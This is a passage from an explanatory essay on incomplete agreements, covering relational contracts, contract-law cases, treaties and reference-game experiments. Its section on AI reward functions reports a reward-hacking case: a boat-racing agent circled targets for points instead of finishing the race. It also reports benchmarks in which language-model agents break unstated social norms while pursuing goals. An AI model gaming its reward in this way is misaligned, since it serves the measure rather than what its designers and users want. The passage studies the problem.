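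For two years, both understandings had led to the same bonuses, so experience could not reveal the difference. Gibbons illustrates this with a psychology test in which children see a cow, some grass and a chicken, and choose the two that belong together. Suppose two partners have established what to do when they meet a cow. One may expect to do the same for grass, because cows eat it, and the other for a chicken, because both are animals. More experience with cows won't resolve the difference. The partners could discuss it beforehand, but only if it occurred to them. Gibbons and Henderson also cite a model in which parties can't discuss some situations until they have been through them together.

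On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem can pull a cord that calls a supervisor and may stop the line. Knowing which problems justify this is part of knowing the job. The worker also needs what Gibbons and Henderson call *relational knowledge*, which includes how the supervisor could respond, which responses would break their unspoken agreement, and what each of them stands to gain or lose. She has to guess at much of this, because when all goes well, nobody breaks the agreement.

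Conflicting interests slow the process further. When a partner does something unexpected, it may be a misunderstanding or cheating, and a cheat has reason to claim it was a misunderstanding. Gibbons and Henderson think parties could in principle establish credibility at once, but that clarity may take years.

Gibbons and Henderson's cases are hard to interpret. Credit Suisse may have understood the bankers and decided that a first-rank investment bank had become too expensive, a possibility that Gibbons and Henderson raise themselves. To isolate the effect of clarity, researchers need to give many pairs the same incentives and see what each pair thinks it has agreed.

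### Rules, principles and an unexpected change

In *Building an Equilibrium*, Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021) studied 121 pairs of buyers and sellers. In each round, the seller chose a quality from 0 to 10 while the buyer chose a price from 0 to 100. The product was worth ten times its quality to the buyer, and the highest quality cost the seller 40. The pair's total earnings were highest at quality 10, where a price of 70 gave each of them 30.

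Before trading, each pair had 15 minutes to chat and write down a non-binding agreement. They knew the game would change after five rounds, but not how. After those rounds, the experimenters described three possible changes. For each, they asked both partners what the agreement required, what they would do, and what they expected the other to do. Then one of the changes took effect. The product's value to the buyer doubled, and in about a third of rounds the buyer could get the highest quality elsewhere for 40, leaving the seller with his costs and no payment. After each round the game had a 10% chance of ending.

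Cooperation was credible in principle. The game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, so partners could expect nine more on average. Even at the payoffs before the change, a buyer who paid nothing would gain 70 once and risk losing 30 in each of those nine rounds. Gibbons and colleagues note that full cooperation was still an equilibrium after the change.

The experimenters sorted the agreements into rules and principles. A rule named a quality and a price, such as a quality of 10 and a price of 70. A principle gave general guidance, such as making total earnings as large as possible and sharing them equally. Once the product's value doubled, keeping the price at 70 would give the buyer 130 and the seller 30. An equal split would require a price of 120.

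Of the 60 pairs who received no further advice, 18 agreed on a principle and 41 on a rule alone. Both groups did about equally well before the change. Afterwards, out of a possible 1,920 points, the pairs with a principle averaged 1,752 and those with only a rule averaged 1,348.

The reason seems to have more to do with partners' willingness to keep their agreement than with its clarity. In pairs with principles, both partners were willing to do what they thought the agreement required almost twice as often as in pairs with only a rule. Perhaps people find it easier to stick to a principle of fair shares than to a price that has become unfair. Pairs with principles also agreed somewhat more often about what their agreement required in the new scenarios, but that difference could easily have been chance. Agreement still mattered. When partners agreed on an efficient plan and both acted on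 their understanding of it, neither ever disappointed the other. Otherwise, at least one usually did.

The other 61 pairs saw a message suggesting that they think about general principles. Of these, 52 agreed on one, but the 61 pairs earned hardly more after the change than the pairs without the message. Price was the main obstacle. In 39 of the pairs that saw the message, the seller started out with the highest quality after the change. Quality over the remaining rounds averaged 9.4 in those pairs where the buyer also paid at least what the seller expected, and 6.6 where the buyer paid less. Both partners gained from a larger total, so they had little reason to argue over quality, but every point on the price moved money from one to the other.

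People who think of principles without prompting may be better partners. The message may also have led pairs to write vague principles, since those pairs rated their agreements as less clear than unprompted pairs with principles did. Either way, the experiment doesn't establish that telling people to agree on principles will make them cooperate better. It gives much stronger evidence that pairs with identical incentives can reach very different understandings in the same 15 minutes, and that the difference can be expensive.

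The same researchers are studying clarity in further experiments. FernUni Schweiz says they want to find out how partners reach a shared understanding under uncertainty when they can't fully observe each other's actions. Those conditions would be closer to the ones in many workplaces. The drug company Merck, for example, wants its researchers to behave almost like academics while still helping to find new drugs, and a manager can't easily tell bad luck in the laboratory from idleness.

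### An AI's objective as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared contracts with the objectives that designers give to AI systems. Designers often train such a system by specifying a *reward function*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. Like lawyers, they cannot foresee every situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle the targets for points instead of finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

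Suppose a company pays someone for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. She will walk around it, although her contract contains nothing about vases. She knows that if she breaks it, she may have to pay for it or lose her job, and that she would feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that the contract has an implied term about vases, which law and custom supply. It is reasonable to sign an incomplete contract because both sides know that such terms exist. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

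Adding a list of norms to the reward would not be enough, in their view, because norms depend too much on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will mind a broken vase. But if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods, they may mind very much. An AI therefore needs a way to work out what the community would accept in each case.

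Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI pursuing its stated reward is in conflict with its designers once that reward differs from what they want. This is their answer to the objection that an AI, unlike an employee, has no interests beyond the goal its designers gave it. A stronger objection today is that their robot knew nothing about vases, whereas language models have learned many norms from an enormous amount of human writing. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), most of the closed models rated the appropriateness of people's behaviour much as human raters did.

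Models do not always apply what they can explain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap and gives the example of models that can describe how to take turns in a coordination game but fail to do so when they play. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the gap with a test similar to the vase test. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro everyday goals in 550 simulated scenes, where the agent could reach each goal by either following or breaking an unstated norm, such as using a crosswalk or waiting in a queue.

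| What the models received | Goal reached and norm followed | Norm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| Goal and a broad reminder, such as "traffic rules" | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| Goal and the specific rule | 50.6% | 63.8% |

When given only the goal, the models reached it in 67.4% of trials, but often broke the norm on the way. They stayed out of private rooms in only 0.7% of trials when unprompted, compared with 71.3% when given the rule. Some of these norms are open to dispute, and they vary between cultures. Still, a term that the employer has to write down is not an implied term, so these models leave much of the original problem unsolved.

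The difficulty seems to be noticing that a norm applies. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro five general norms retrieved from a large collection, it followed the relevant norm in 24.5% of trials, hardly more than the 21.6% without help. When they described the relevant objects and people in the scene, without mentioning any norm, it followed the norm in 67.1%. Like most of the listeners in Wang and colleagues' experiment, it could often make the inference but needed a cue.

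A usage of trade may exist in only one place, and knowing general norms is little help with such a custom. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study that Hadfield co-wrote, tested whether models could learn such customs by watching. A model spends 200 steps as a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café, that enforces an arbitrary rule about where to walk or how to queue. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red X that everybody can see. The model then has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

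Claude Opus 5 did best among the models, completing its tasks without breaking an unstated rule 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 44.0% of the time, but its score rose to 90.7% when the experimenters told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in working out the rule. Humans scored 88.0%, though this counts only the best of about four attempts at each rule.

The models learned mostly from their own red Xs, less from other people's, and almost nothing from watching people do things without getting one. GPT-5.6 Sol once believed that nobody could move within six squares of a member of another group. It saw others make 173 such moves without a penalty, but kept its belief until it received a red X itself. In Nanakuli's case, the court let a jury infer a course of performance from two price rises.

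## Agreements that each side read differently

A court can use custom or past dealings to fill a gap in a contract once someone points it out. Some disputes arise because neither party noticed a gap. Each thought the wording had a definite meaning, but they understood it differently.

Suppose a bakery agrees to supply a café with rolls for a year at 50 cents each, with the price to "follow the price of flour". The baker has always raised his prices in proportion, so he would charge twice as much for rolls if flour cost twice as much. The café's owner once worked for a caterer who passed on only the extra cost of ingredients. A roll contains 10 cents' worth of flour, so she would expect to pay 60 cents in that case. Neither has thought of the other reading, so neither asks. For eight months the price of flour hardly changes, and the café pays 50 cents a roll. Then the price of flour doubles,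 and the baker bills the café a dollar a roll.

Like Ben's "will do" about the cake, the signatures on the contract didn't reveal the difference, because each owner would have signed no matter which rule the other had in mind. Eight months of smooth deliveries didn't reveal it either, because both readings led to the same price, just as both ideas of a fair bonus had led to the same result at CS First Boston. By the time the difference appears, both owners will have planned around their own reading, and whoever gives way will lose money.

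### Two ships named Peerless

The standard example is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 case in the English Court of Exchequer. The seller had agreed to sell 125 bales of Indian cotton "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay". Two ships called *Peerless* sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller offered cotton from the December ship. The buyers refused it and said they had meant the October ship.

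Milward, the seller's lawyer, argued that any ship called *Peerless* could carry the cotton, because the contract named a ship only so that the deal would end if the ship sank. Chief Baron Pollock replied that this was like letting someone who had sold goods in warehouse A deliver similar goods from warehouse B. Milward also argued that an intention doesn't count unless a party states it when making the contract.

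Mellish, for the buyers, answered that the contract did not show which ship named *Peerless* the parties meant. Once it emerged that there were two, he argued, each side could bring evidence of the one it had in mind. If they had different ships in mind, they had never agreed on the same thing, and there was no binding contract. The judges stopped him there and decided for the buyers without giving reasons.

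No witness testified about what the parties had meant. The seller had argued that the buyers' story would be no defence even if it were true, so the judges had to assume it was true, though it may not have been. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, point out that the price of cotton fell between the arrivals of the two ships, which gave the buyers a good reason to want to avoid taking the December cotton. The best evidence for their story would be that they had looked for their bales when the October ship docked, but the judges had no occasion to ask whether they did.

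The seller was left with cotton worth less than the agreed price. If the price had risen instead, the buyers would probably have accepted the December cotton without objecting to the ship, and nobody would have discovered the misunderstanding. Disputes of this kind therefore reach the courts mainly when one side regrets the bargain, which makes it hard to tell whether that side was honestly confused or is making an excuse.

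### What is chicken?

Almost a century later, an American judge had much more evidence to weigh. In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp.*, Friendly (1960) described the issue as "what is chicken?"

A Swiss company bought frozen chicken from B.N.S., a New York firm, under two contracts dated 2 May 1957. Both called for "US Fresh Frozen Chicken, Grade A, Government Inspected" in two sizes. The larger birds, of 2½ to 3 pounds, cost 33 cents a pound. When the first shipment reached Switzerland, the buyer found that the larger birds were old and fit only for stewing, and complained. B.N.S. sent more birds of the same kind under the second contract.

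The buyer had negotiated by cable, mostly in German, but used the English word "chicken". It said it chose this word because it understood "chicken" to mean only young birds, whereas the German *Huhn* covers both frying and stewing birds. The seller, B.N.S., had just entered the poultry trade and believed that any chicken of the right weight and quality would do.

Ernest Bauer of B.N.S. testified that he asked Stovicek, the man who had shown him the buyer's first cable, what kind of chickens the buyer wanted. Stovicek said any kind. Bauer then asked in German whether the cable meant *Huhn*, and Stovicek said it did. If Bauer's and the buyer's accounts are both true, the buyer chose an English word to rule out the meaning that its go-between then confirmed. Friendly held that the buyer could not rely on the cable and reject the explanation given by the man it had entrusted with the cable.

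Witnesses from the trade disagreed about whether "chicken" included stewing chickens, and two who said it did not had not relied on that meaning in their own dealings. A buyer for a chain of Swiss cooperatives testified that he would take "chicken" to mean a broiler, a young bird, but he wrote "broiler" when he wanted one. An officer of one of B.N.S.'s suppliers also said that the word excluded stewing chickens. Yet when B.N.S. asked him for "chickens", he asked which kind, and he later had B.N.S. change its order to "stewing chickens". The operator of a processing plant, however, testified that "Chicken is everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey", and the Department of Agriculture's regulations listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken. Since B.N.S. was new to the trade, the buyer in the case could not rely on a trade usage without showing that B.N.S. knew of it, or that it was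 too well established to miss.

The price, like the regulations, supported B.N.S.'s reading. The two contracts called for 125,000 pounds of larger birds at 33 cents a pound. Young birds of that size then cost 35 to 37 cents, and B.N.S. obtained older ones for 30. It would have lost between $2,500 and $5,000 by supplying young birds and made $3,750, before other costs, by supplying old ones. Friendly thought the buyer could hardly have expected B.N.S. to take a loss on purpose, though he allowed that the buyer might not have known the market well enough to notice that the price was too low for young birds.

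Friendly dismissed the claim with costs. As the plaintiff, the buyer had to prove that the contract used "chicken" in the narrower sense, and it had not. It had paid more than the market price for stewing birds and received no compensation. He found that B.N.S. had honestly believed the contract allowed it to deliver such birds, and saw no need to decide what the buyer had believed.

Friendly quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that a contract depends on the parties' having said the same thing, whatever they meant. *Raffles* looks wrong by that test, since both parties said "Peerless". The cases differ in the evidence an outsider could have used. Nothing in *Raffles* favoured one ship over the other, while the regulations, the prices and Stovicek's answers all favoured the broader meaning of "chicken".

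### Who should have known

Section 20 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, turns on what each party could have known about the other's meaning. Open Casebook's *Formation* reprints the rule, which applies when the parties attach "materially different meanings" to their words. Applied to a seller who means the December *Peerless* and a buyer who means the October one, it gives these results:

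| What the parties knew about each other's meaning | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither knew, or had reason to know, which ship the other meant | No contract |
| Both knew, or both had reason to know | No contract |
| The buyer knew that the seller meant December, and the seller did not know that the buyer meant October | A contract for the December cotton |
| The seller had reason to know that the buyer meant October, and the buyer had no reason to know that the seller meant December | A contract for the October cotton |

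A party who knew what the other meant does worse than one who carelessly failed to realize it. If the buyer knew that the seller meant December, the December meaning applies even if the seller could have worked out that the buyer meant October. So anyone who notices the other reading before signing gains nothing by keeping quiet about it. If both sides are equally innocent or equally at fault, neither side's meaning applies, and any loss stays with whoever has already suffered it.

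A 1907 case in the same collection shows how a court decides what someone had reason to know. Embry ran the sample department of a wholesale dry goods company in St. Louis for $2,000 a year. Eight days after his contract ran out, he told the company's president, McKittrick, that he would leave at once unless he got a contract for another year. By Embry's account, McKittrick asked how the department was doing, told him to go ahead and get his salesmen out, and added "don't let that worry you". Embry went back to work, and the company dismissed him the following March.

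McKittrick testified that he had been busy with a report for the shareholders and had put off the question. The trial judge told the jury that there was a contract only if both men had intended one. The appeal court held that this instruction was wrong. If McKittrick had spoken as Embry said, any reasonable person in Embry's position would have taken the words as a yes, and McKittrick's private intention did not matter. The court ordered a new trial.

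The words "don't let that worry you" amount to a yes only when said to a man who has just threatened to leave. To decide what McKittrick had reason to know, the court therefore had to work out what the two men could take for granted in that conversation. Judges who do this rely partly on their own sense of what words ordinarily mean, and they are not very good at estimating how many people share it.

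### People who think most others read it their way

Solan and colleagues tested this with 120 people waiting at a snack stand in a park and 64 judges attending a conference. Each person read one of two stories about an insurance claim. In one, workers who tested sandblasting equipment breathed in contaminated sand and fell ill, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the other, a ski resort's dynamite shook a house a quarter of a mile away, and the question was whether "earth movement" had damaged it. Participants answered yes, no or can't decide, and then estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them. The judges estimated this separately for other judges and for laypeople. The table shows the estimated and actual agreement within each group for the yes and no answers.

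| Group and question | Answer | Share who gave it | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, pollution | Yes | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| Laypeople, pollution | No | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| Laypeople, earth movement | Yes | 40.0% | 67.4% |
| Laypeople, earth movement | No | 40.0% | 63.1% |
| Judges, pollution | Yes | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| Judges, pollution | No | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Judges, earth movement | Yes | 22.6% | 71.0% |
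| Judges, earth movement | No | 71.0% | 72.5% |

Psychologists call this *false consensus bias*, the tendency to think that one's own view is more common than it is. Laypeople overestimated agreement by an average of 19 percentage points for pollution and 24 for earth movement. The judges overestimated it by 26 and 15 points, though only four judges gave the "yes" answer on pollution. Sympathy for one side does not explain the laypeople's answers. About as many said the sand was pollution when that meant the insurer had to pay (14 of 30) as when it meant the insurer did not have to (13 of 30).

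Most of the estimates in the table are close to what someone could reasonably guess from her own answer alone. If she starts by treating every possible level of agreement as equally likely and then counts her own answer as evidence, a standard result in probability implies that she should expect (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or about 67%, of others to agree with her. This guess would be too low for easy questions and too high for disputed ones, which are the ones that end up in court.

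A larger study fits this explanation. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) asked 1,380 people similar questions about 25 insurance terms. In one question, a policy covers damage "from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and a strong wind drives waves from a lake into a house. People overestimated agreement by about 15 points on questions that the researchers expected to be controversial, but slightly underestimated it on some questions where nearly everyone agreed. Their estimates rose by only about a fifth of a point for each extra point of actual agreement, so they could barely tell disputed wording from clear wording.

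The researchers concluded that they had shown a false consensus bias themselves. They had written a set of cases that they thought the policies clearly did not cover, but only 72% of answers to these were "no". Warning people about the bias may not help much. Solan and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement told students about it, and the students' estimates remained just as biased.

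False consensus doesn't fully explain why parties sign without asking. A café owner who thought a third of people would read the flour clause differently should ask the baker, since asking takes almost no effort. But people give such estimates after being shown the disputed case, which neither owner had imagined when they signed. Overconfidence does more harm once the dispute has started, because it makes settlement harder.

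Suppose the café and the bakery are arguing over $10,000, and a trial would cost each of them $1,000. Each estimates the share of people who would agree with it and treats that as its chance of winning. If both estimate 65%, the bakery expects to gain 0.65 × $10,000 − $1,000 = $5,500 from a trial and will refuse any smaller offer. The café expects to lose 0.35 × $10,000 + $1,000 = $4,500 and will refuse to pay more, so no settlement satisfies both. If both thought their chances were even, they would both prefer any payment between $4,000 and $6,000 to a trial.

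### The Treaty of Waitangi

An agreement written in two languages leaves more room for different readings, and nations have few courts to settle the disputes that follow. In February 1840, William Hobson signed a treaty on Britain's behalf with Māori chiefs in the north of New Zealand. In the English text, the chiefs ceded sovereignty to the Queen. In the Māori text, which they heard and signed, they ceded *kāwanatanga*, a word for government formed from the Māori version of "governor", and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, their full chiefly authority. A chief could easily have thought that he had accepted a governor for the settlers and kept his own power.

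The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, decided that the chiefs had understood the treaty in much this way. Its *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) explains that the British drafted the treaty in English and then translated it. On 5 February 1840 they read the Māori text aloud to the chiefs. Hobson and his agents described it as giving Britain power to control British subjects and so protect Māori. The chiefs asked questions before they signed, and some sought an assurance that the Governor would be their equal.

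The Tribunal concluded from this that the chiefs had not given up the authority to make and enforce law over their own people and lands. They had agreed to share power with a governor who had a different sphere of authority. The Tribunal held Britain responsible for making the terms clear, since Britain had drafted and explained the treaty. It based the agreement on what the chiefs were told and assented to, and gave no weight to intentions that Britain had not disclosed. An American court could reach a similar result under section 20, because Britain knew that it wanted sovereignty and had reason to know, from the chiefs' questions about equality, that they were agreeing to something less.

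According to the NZ Herald, the Tribunal had stated in earlier reports that Māori ceded sovereignty, and it reversed that position in 2014. The 2014 finding covers only the chiefs who signed in the Bay of Islands and Hokianga in February 1840, and leaves open how the Crown later acquired the sovereignty it now exercises.

Some historians think the two texts differ less than this account implies. The legal historian Ned Fletcher has argued that the British officials who framed the English text understood sovereignty as a power to govern settlers and keep the peace, which left room for Māori to govern themselves. If he is right, the chiefs may have understood the treaty much as its framers did, and the serious misreading came from later governments, which took "sovereignty" to mean complete control. His argument is hard to reconcile with the Tribunal's statement that Britain wanted the power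 to make law for Māori as well as Europeans.

It is also unclear whether anyone meant to mislead the chiefs. The Hokianga scholar Patu Hohepa, quoted in the Northland Age, called the English version "fraudulent" and said it was not a translation of the Māori one. The Tribunal is more restrained in its summary, faulting Hobson and his agents for failing to explain Britain's aims clearly. An official who stressed protection and skipped over law-making may have been hiding what the chiefs would not welcome, or describing what he thought would matter most in practice. Either way, Britain went on to govern the whole country, and Māori bore the consequences of the misunderstanding.

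### The Treaty of Wuchale

The evidence of bad faith is stronger in the treaty that Italy made with Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia on 2 May 1889. Italy had supported Menelik's rise to power (Thought Provokers, *Wichale*), and Count Pietro Antonelli negotiated for Italy. The two sides disagreed over Article 17, which covered Ethiopia's dealings with other countries. *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty* (Rubenson, 1964) translates both versions. In the Italian version, the Emperor "consents to avail himself" of the Italian government for all his negotiations with other powers. In the Amharic version, "it shall be possible for him" to communicate with the kings of Europe with Italy's assistance.

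The Amharic text of the Treaty of Wuchale allowed Menelik II of Ethiopia to communicate with other governments through Italy when it suited him. The Italian government read its own text as requiring him to do so. Another clause made matters worse by stating that the two versions agreed perfectly and were equally authoritative, so anyone who trusted it had no reason to compare them.

In October 1889, Francesco Crispi's government in Rome notified other powers of Article 17 and treated Ethiopia as an Italian protectorate, a state whose foreign affairs Italy controlled. Menelik seems not to have known, and in December he wrote directly to Queen Victoria, the German Emperor and the French President. The replies from London and Berlin appear to have revealed the difference to him, more than a year after he signed. Kaiser Wilhelm, for example, assured him that the Italian government would give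 his wishes sympathetic consideration. In August 1890 Menelik wrote to the King of Italy about the article. He refused Italian protection, and diplomacy failed to settle the matter. In 1896 his army defeated the Italians at Adwa, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's complete independence.

Historians have argued about who was to blame. Several Italian writers accused Menelik of breaking his word, or suspected his interpreter, Yosēf, of mistranslating. Rubenson blames Antonelli, who knew some Amharic and had written the Italian draft himself. Italy had earlier offered to pass on the Emperor's letters. Antonelli turned this offer into an obligation in the Italian text and left the obligation out of the Amharic one.

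*Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli* (Giglio, 1965) blames Crispi instead. In Giglio's account, Italy did want to oblige Menelik to send his messages to other governments through it, but Menelik refused and Antonelli agreed to make this optional. The Amharic text recorded the agreement correctly. Antonelli, who cared more about what people said than what they wrote, left the Italian draft as he had brought it from Rome. Crispi then took advantage of its wording against Antonelli's advice.

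Rubenson and Giglio disagree about when the abuse began, but they agree that the Amharic text expressed what Menelik had accepted. Antonelli's own account supports them. He reported that when Menelik asked whether using the Italian government was a matter of friendship or obligation, he answered that it was friendship. If so, at least one Italian negotiator knew how the Emperor read the article. Under a rule like section 20, Menelik's meaning would have prevailed, but there was no court to apply such a rule.

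Italy wanted influence over Ethiopia and Menelik wanted independence, so a better translation might not have kept the peace. But it would have exposed this conflict before anyone relied on Article 17. According to Giglio, Antonelli had permission to change the article or drop it altogether, so the two sides could probably have had a treaty without it.

### Honest mistakes, exploited mistakes and deliberate vagueness

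Friendly saw the chicken case as an honest misunderstanding. B.N.S. believed its own reading, and Friendly was willing to assume that the buyer believed its own too. Since neither side had anything to hide, a plain question could have prevented a mistake of this kind. The supplier who asked B.N.S. whether it wanted fowl or frying chickens avoided the same trouble.

At Wuchale, someone on the Italian side knew of the difference and used it. Asking would not reliably prevent this, because the other party can give a false or soothing answer, as Antonelli may have done. The remedy has to remove the gain from silence or a false answer. Section 20 does this by holding a party to the meaning it knew the other side had. An honest misunderstanding can also be exploited later, which is how Article 17 developed if Giglio is right. The buyers in *Raffles* may have been honestly mistaken about the ship,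 but the fall in the price of cotton gave them a reason to exploit the mistake.

Parties who use the same wording repeatedly can more easily exploit it. Solan and colleagues argue that insurers learn from past lawsuits how courts read a phrase and can choose broad wording that their customers will read more narrowly. One federal court in Kansas held that a policy's pollution exclusion clearly covered metal fragments in cattle feed, which few truckers buying insurance would have guessed. Declaring that there was no contract would leave the customer uninsured, so courts usually read unclear insurance policies in the customer's favour. But a judge who wrongly thinks that everyone shares his reading will not see that the wording is unclear, so Solan and colleagues want judges to treat disagreement among courts as evidence of ambiguity.

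Sometimes both sides know that a term is unclear and prefer it that way. In November 1967, the United Nations Security Council called for Israel's forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Arab governments took this to mean all the territories, while Israel held that the extent of withdrawal was still to be negotiated. The British diplomats who drafted the resolution had deliberately left out the word "the" before "territories". A text that settled the question either way would probably have failed, whereas the Council adopted this one unanimously. The dispute over its meaning continues.

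Whether to leave a clause vague depends on how likely the open question is to arise and how much a later quarrel would cost. Suppose the baker and the café's owner had noticed the two readings of the flour clause before signing. Their contract is worth $10,000 to them together, and if they insist on settling the clause first, there is a 20% chance that the talks will collapse, so insisting costs them 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000 on average. If they leave the clause open and the price of flour doubles, the quarrel will cost them $4,000. If the chance of that is 10%, leaving the clause open costs them $400 on average. They should insist only if the chance of the price doubling is above 50%.

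Under the Uniform Commercial Code provisions that Open Casebook reprints, an American sale of goods can be binding even if the parties leave some terms open, provided that they meant to make a contract and a court has a reasonably certain basis for a remedy. If they leave the price to be agreed later and then fail to agree, the buyer owes a price that is reasonable at the time of delivery. But if they intended to be bound only once they agreed on a price, there is no contract.

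Leaving a term open works only if both parties know it is open. The Tribunal found that the chiefs at Waitangi would have understood that they and the Governor would work out questions of authority case by case where Māori and Europeans lived side by side. Leaving those questions open could have been sensible, since the two peoples had barely begun to live together. But a British official who believed the treaty had already transferred sovereignty would have seen nothing left to negotiate.

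## What repeated contact adds, and what a change of partner costs

The baker and the café's owner dealt with each other for eight months without discovering that they read the flour clause differently. People learn much more from repeated contact when each exchange quickly shows whether they have understood each other. Psychologists study this with *reference games*, in which one player describes a picture and the other must pick it out. When the same pictures keep coming up, the players can learn which words work with this particular partner.

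### How descriptions get shorter

Most of these games use tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes, because people have no agreed names for them. In 1986, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had eight pairs play six rounds with the same twelve tangrams. One partner, the director, described the figures, and the other, the matcher, arranged a scrambled set in the director's order. In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019), Hawkins, Frank and Goodman moved the game online and analysed the messages of 83 pairs. Their directors described one figure at a time, the matchers clicked on a figure, and both then saw whether it was the right one.

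Descriptions shrink quickly as partners repeat them, and most of the shortening happens early. In a 1964 experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, an "upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" became "martini". In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) analysed spoken games by 42 pairs of people. The pairs used about half as many content words per figure halfway through a session as at the start, and about 30% as many near the end. The number of turns per figure fell from about five to about two by the middle and then hardly changed.

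Matchers also say less as the game goes on. In Hawkins and colleagues' games, 75% of matchers sent at least one message in the first round, often a question such as "is it standing?", but only 4% did in the last round.

Different pairs end up with different labels. Early descriptions of a figure tended to be similar, since most directors listed several of its features. One director began by describing a person raising their arms like a choir singer and ended with "choir singer", while other pairs called the same figure "ghost", "flying" or "angel". Of the words in the final descriptions, 57% had appeared in the first ones. Words that a director had used for only one figure were the most likely to survive, which makes sense, because a word like "leg" fits several tangrams and does little to identify one.

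Practice at describing odd shapes can't fully explain why descriptions get shorter. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects*, a 2025 study of 151 pairs, found that people used fewer words for figures they had already discussed but not for figures they hadn't. Directors also shortened a description less if the matcher had picked the wrong figure the last time. When Michel Hupet and Yves Chantraine asked people in 1992 to describe the same figures repeatedly for someone who would read the descriptions later, the descriptions did not get shorter, and some got longer.

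### Why the first success teaches the most

*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) explains the shortening with a model in which the speaker gradually learns what words mean to one listener. Suppose Ana wants Ben to pick one of two figures, and she could call it "skater" or "dancer". She thinks each word has a 0.55 chance of meaning that figure to Ben, so if she uses only one word, she expects a 0.45 chance that he will pick the other figure.

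If Ana uses both words, they both point to the right figure with probability 0.55², or about 0.30, and both point to the wrong one with probability 0.45², or about 0.20. In the remaining half of cases, the words contradict each other and leave Ben undecided. The longer description cuts the chance of misleading him from 0.45 to 0.20. It doesn't make him right more often, because he is still right 55% of the time if he guesses when undecided. But the model penalizes a confident mistake much more than indecision, so Ana begins with both words.

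Now suppose Ben picks the right figure. He was certain to if he took both words to mean that figure, had an even chance if the words contradicted each other, and had no chance if he took both to mean the other figure. By Bayes' rule, the probability that "skater" alone would work rises from 0.55 to about 0.78. If his understanding of the words stays the same, a second success raises it to 0.85 and a third to 0.92, so Ana learns more from the first success than from the next two together. Soon one word is nearly as safe as two and takes less effort, so she drops the other. In the full model Ben also learns, which speeds up the process.

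The simpler theory that partners just copy each other's words doesn't explain why their descriptions get shorter. Copying would explain why they settle on the same description, but that could just as easily be the long one. Copying also can't explain why speakers shorten their descriptions when the listener isn't allowed to say anything and the speaker sees only whether the listener chose correctly.

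### Agreements with one partner

In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark gave the name *conceptual pact* to a way of describing something that two people settle on together and can renegotiate. A pact belongs to one pair, whereas people expect strangers to follow a convention. Anyone can order an "espresso" in an unfamiliar café, but someone who joins a tangram game late will often have no idea what "martini" refers to. (Many researchers call both of these conventions.)

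Speakers adjust when they can see that their partner has changed. In a 1992 experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark let pairs play six rounds of a game and then replaced the listener with someone new to it. The speakers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again with the new partner. This adjustment kept mistakes rare, and listeners misunderstood only about 2.3% of the time over the whole experiment.

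If every pair starts again from nothing, it is hard to see how a whole community comes to share any words. Hawkins and colleagues compare three ways of learning from a series of partners:

- An agent with *complete pooling* puts everything it learns into one stock of word meanings and uses it with everybody.
- An agent with *no pooling* keeps separate expectations for each partner and starts from scratch with a new one.
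- An agent with *partial pooling* learns about each partner separately but also forms a view of what people in the group generally mean. After one partner, it can't tell whether "skater" was that person's quirk. After three who all use it, the word is probably safe with a fourth.

To test how far people apply what they learn from one partner to others, researchers put 92 people into 23 groups of four. Each person played 16 turns with each of the other three, one partner after another, always with the same four tangrams. Descriptions got shorter with each partner and longer again when a new one arrived. Complete pooling, in which people apply everything they learn from one partner to all the others, doesn't predict that lengthening. But the opening description also got shorter from one new partner to the next, which isn't predicted if people learn about each partner separately (no pooling).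 People who were not currently playing together also gradually came to use the same words.

The shorter openings alone are weak evidence of partial pooling, because people may have become better at the task over the three games. The shared wording is better evidence, because groups that saw the same figures settled on different words, and practice alone would not lead the members of a group to use the same ones.

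### When two laboratory firms merge

People who know that a newcomer lacks their private wording may still underestimate how much trouble this will cause. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, tested this by treating pairs of students as firms. Each pair had the same 16 photographs of offices. In every round, the "manager" had to get the "employee" to pick out eight of them in the right order. Each started the round with a dollar and lost a third of a cent for every second they took. They swapped roles after each round.

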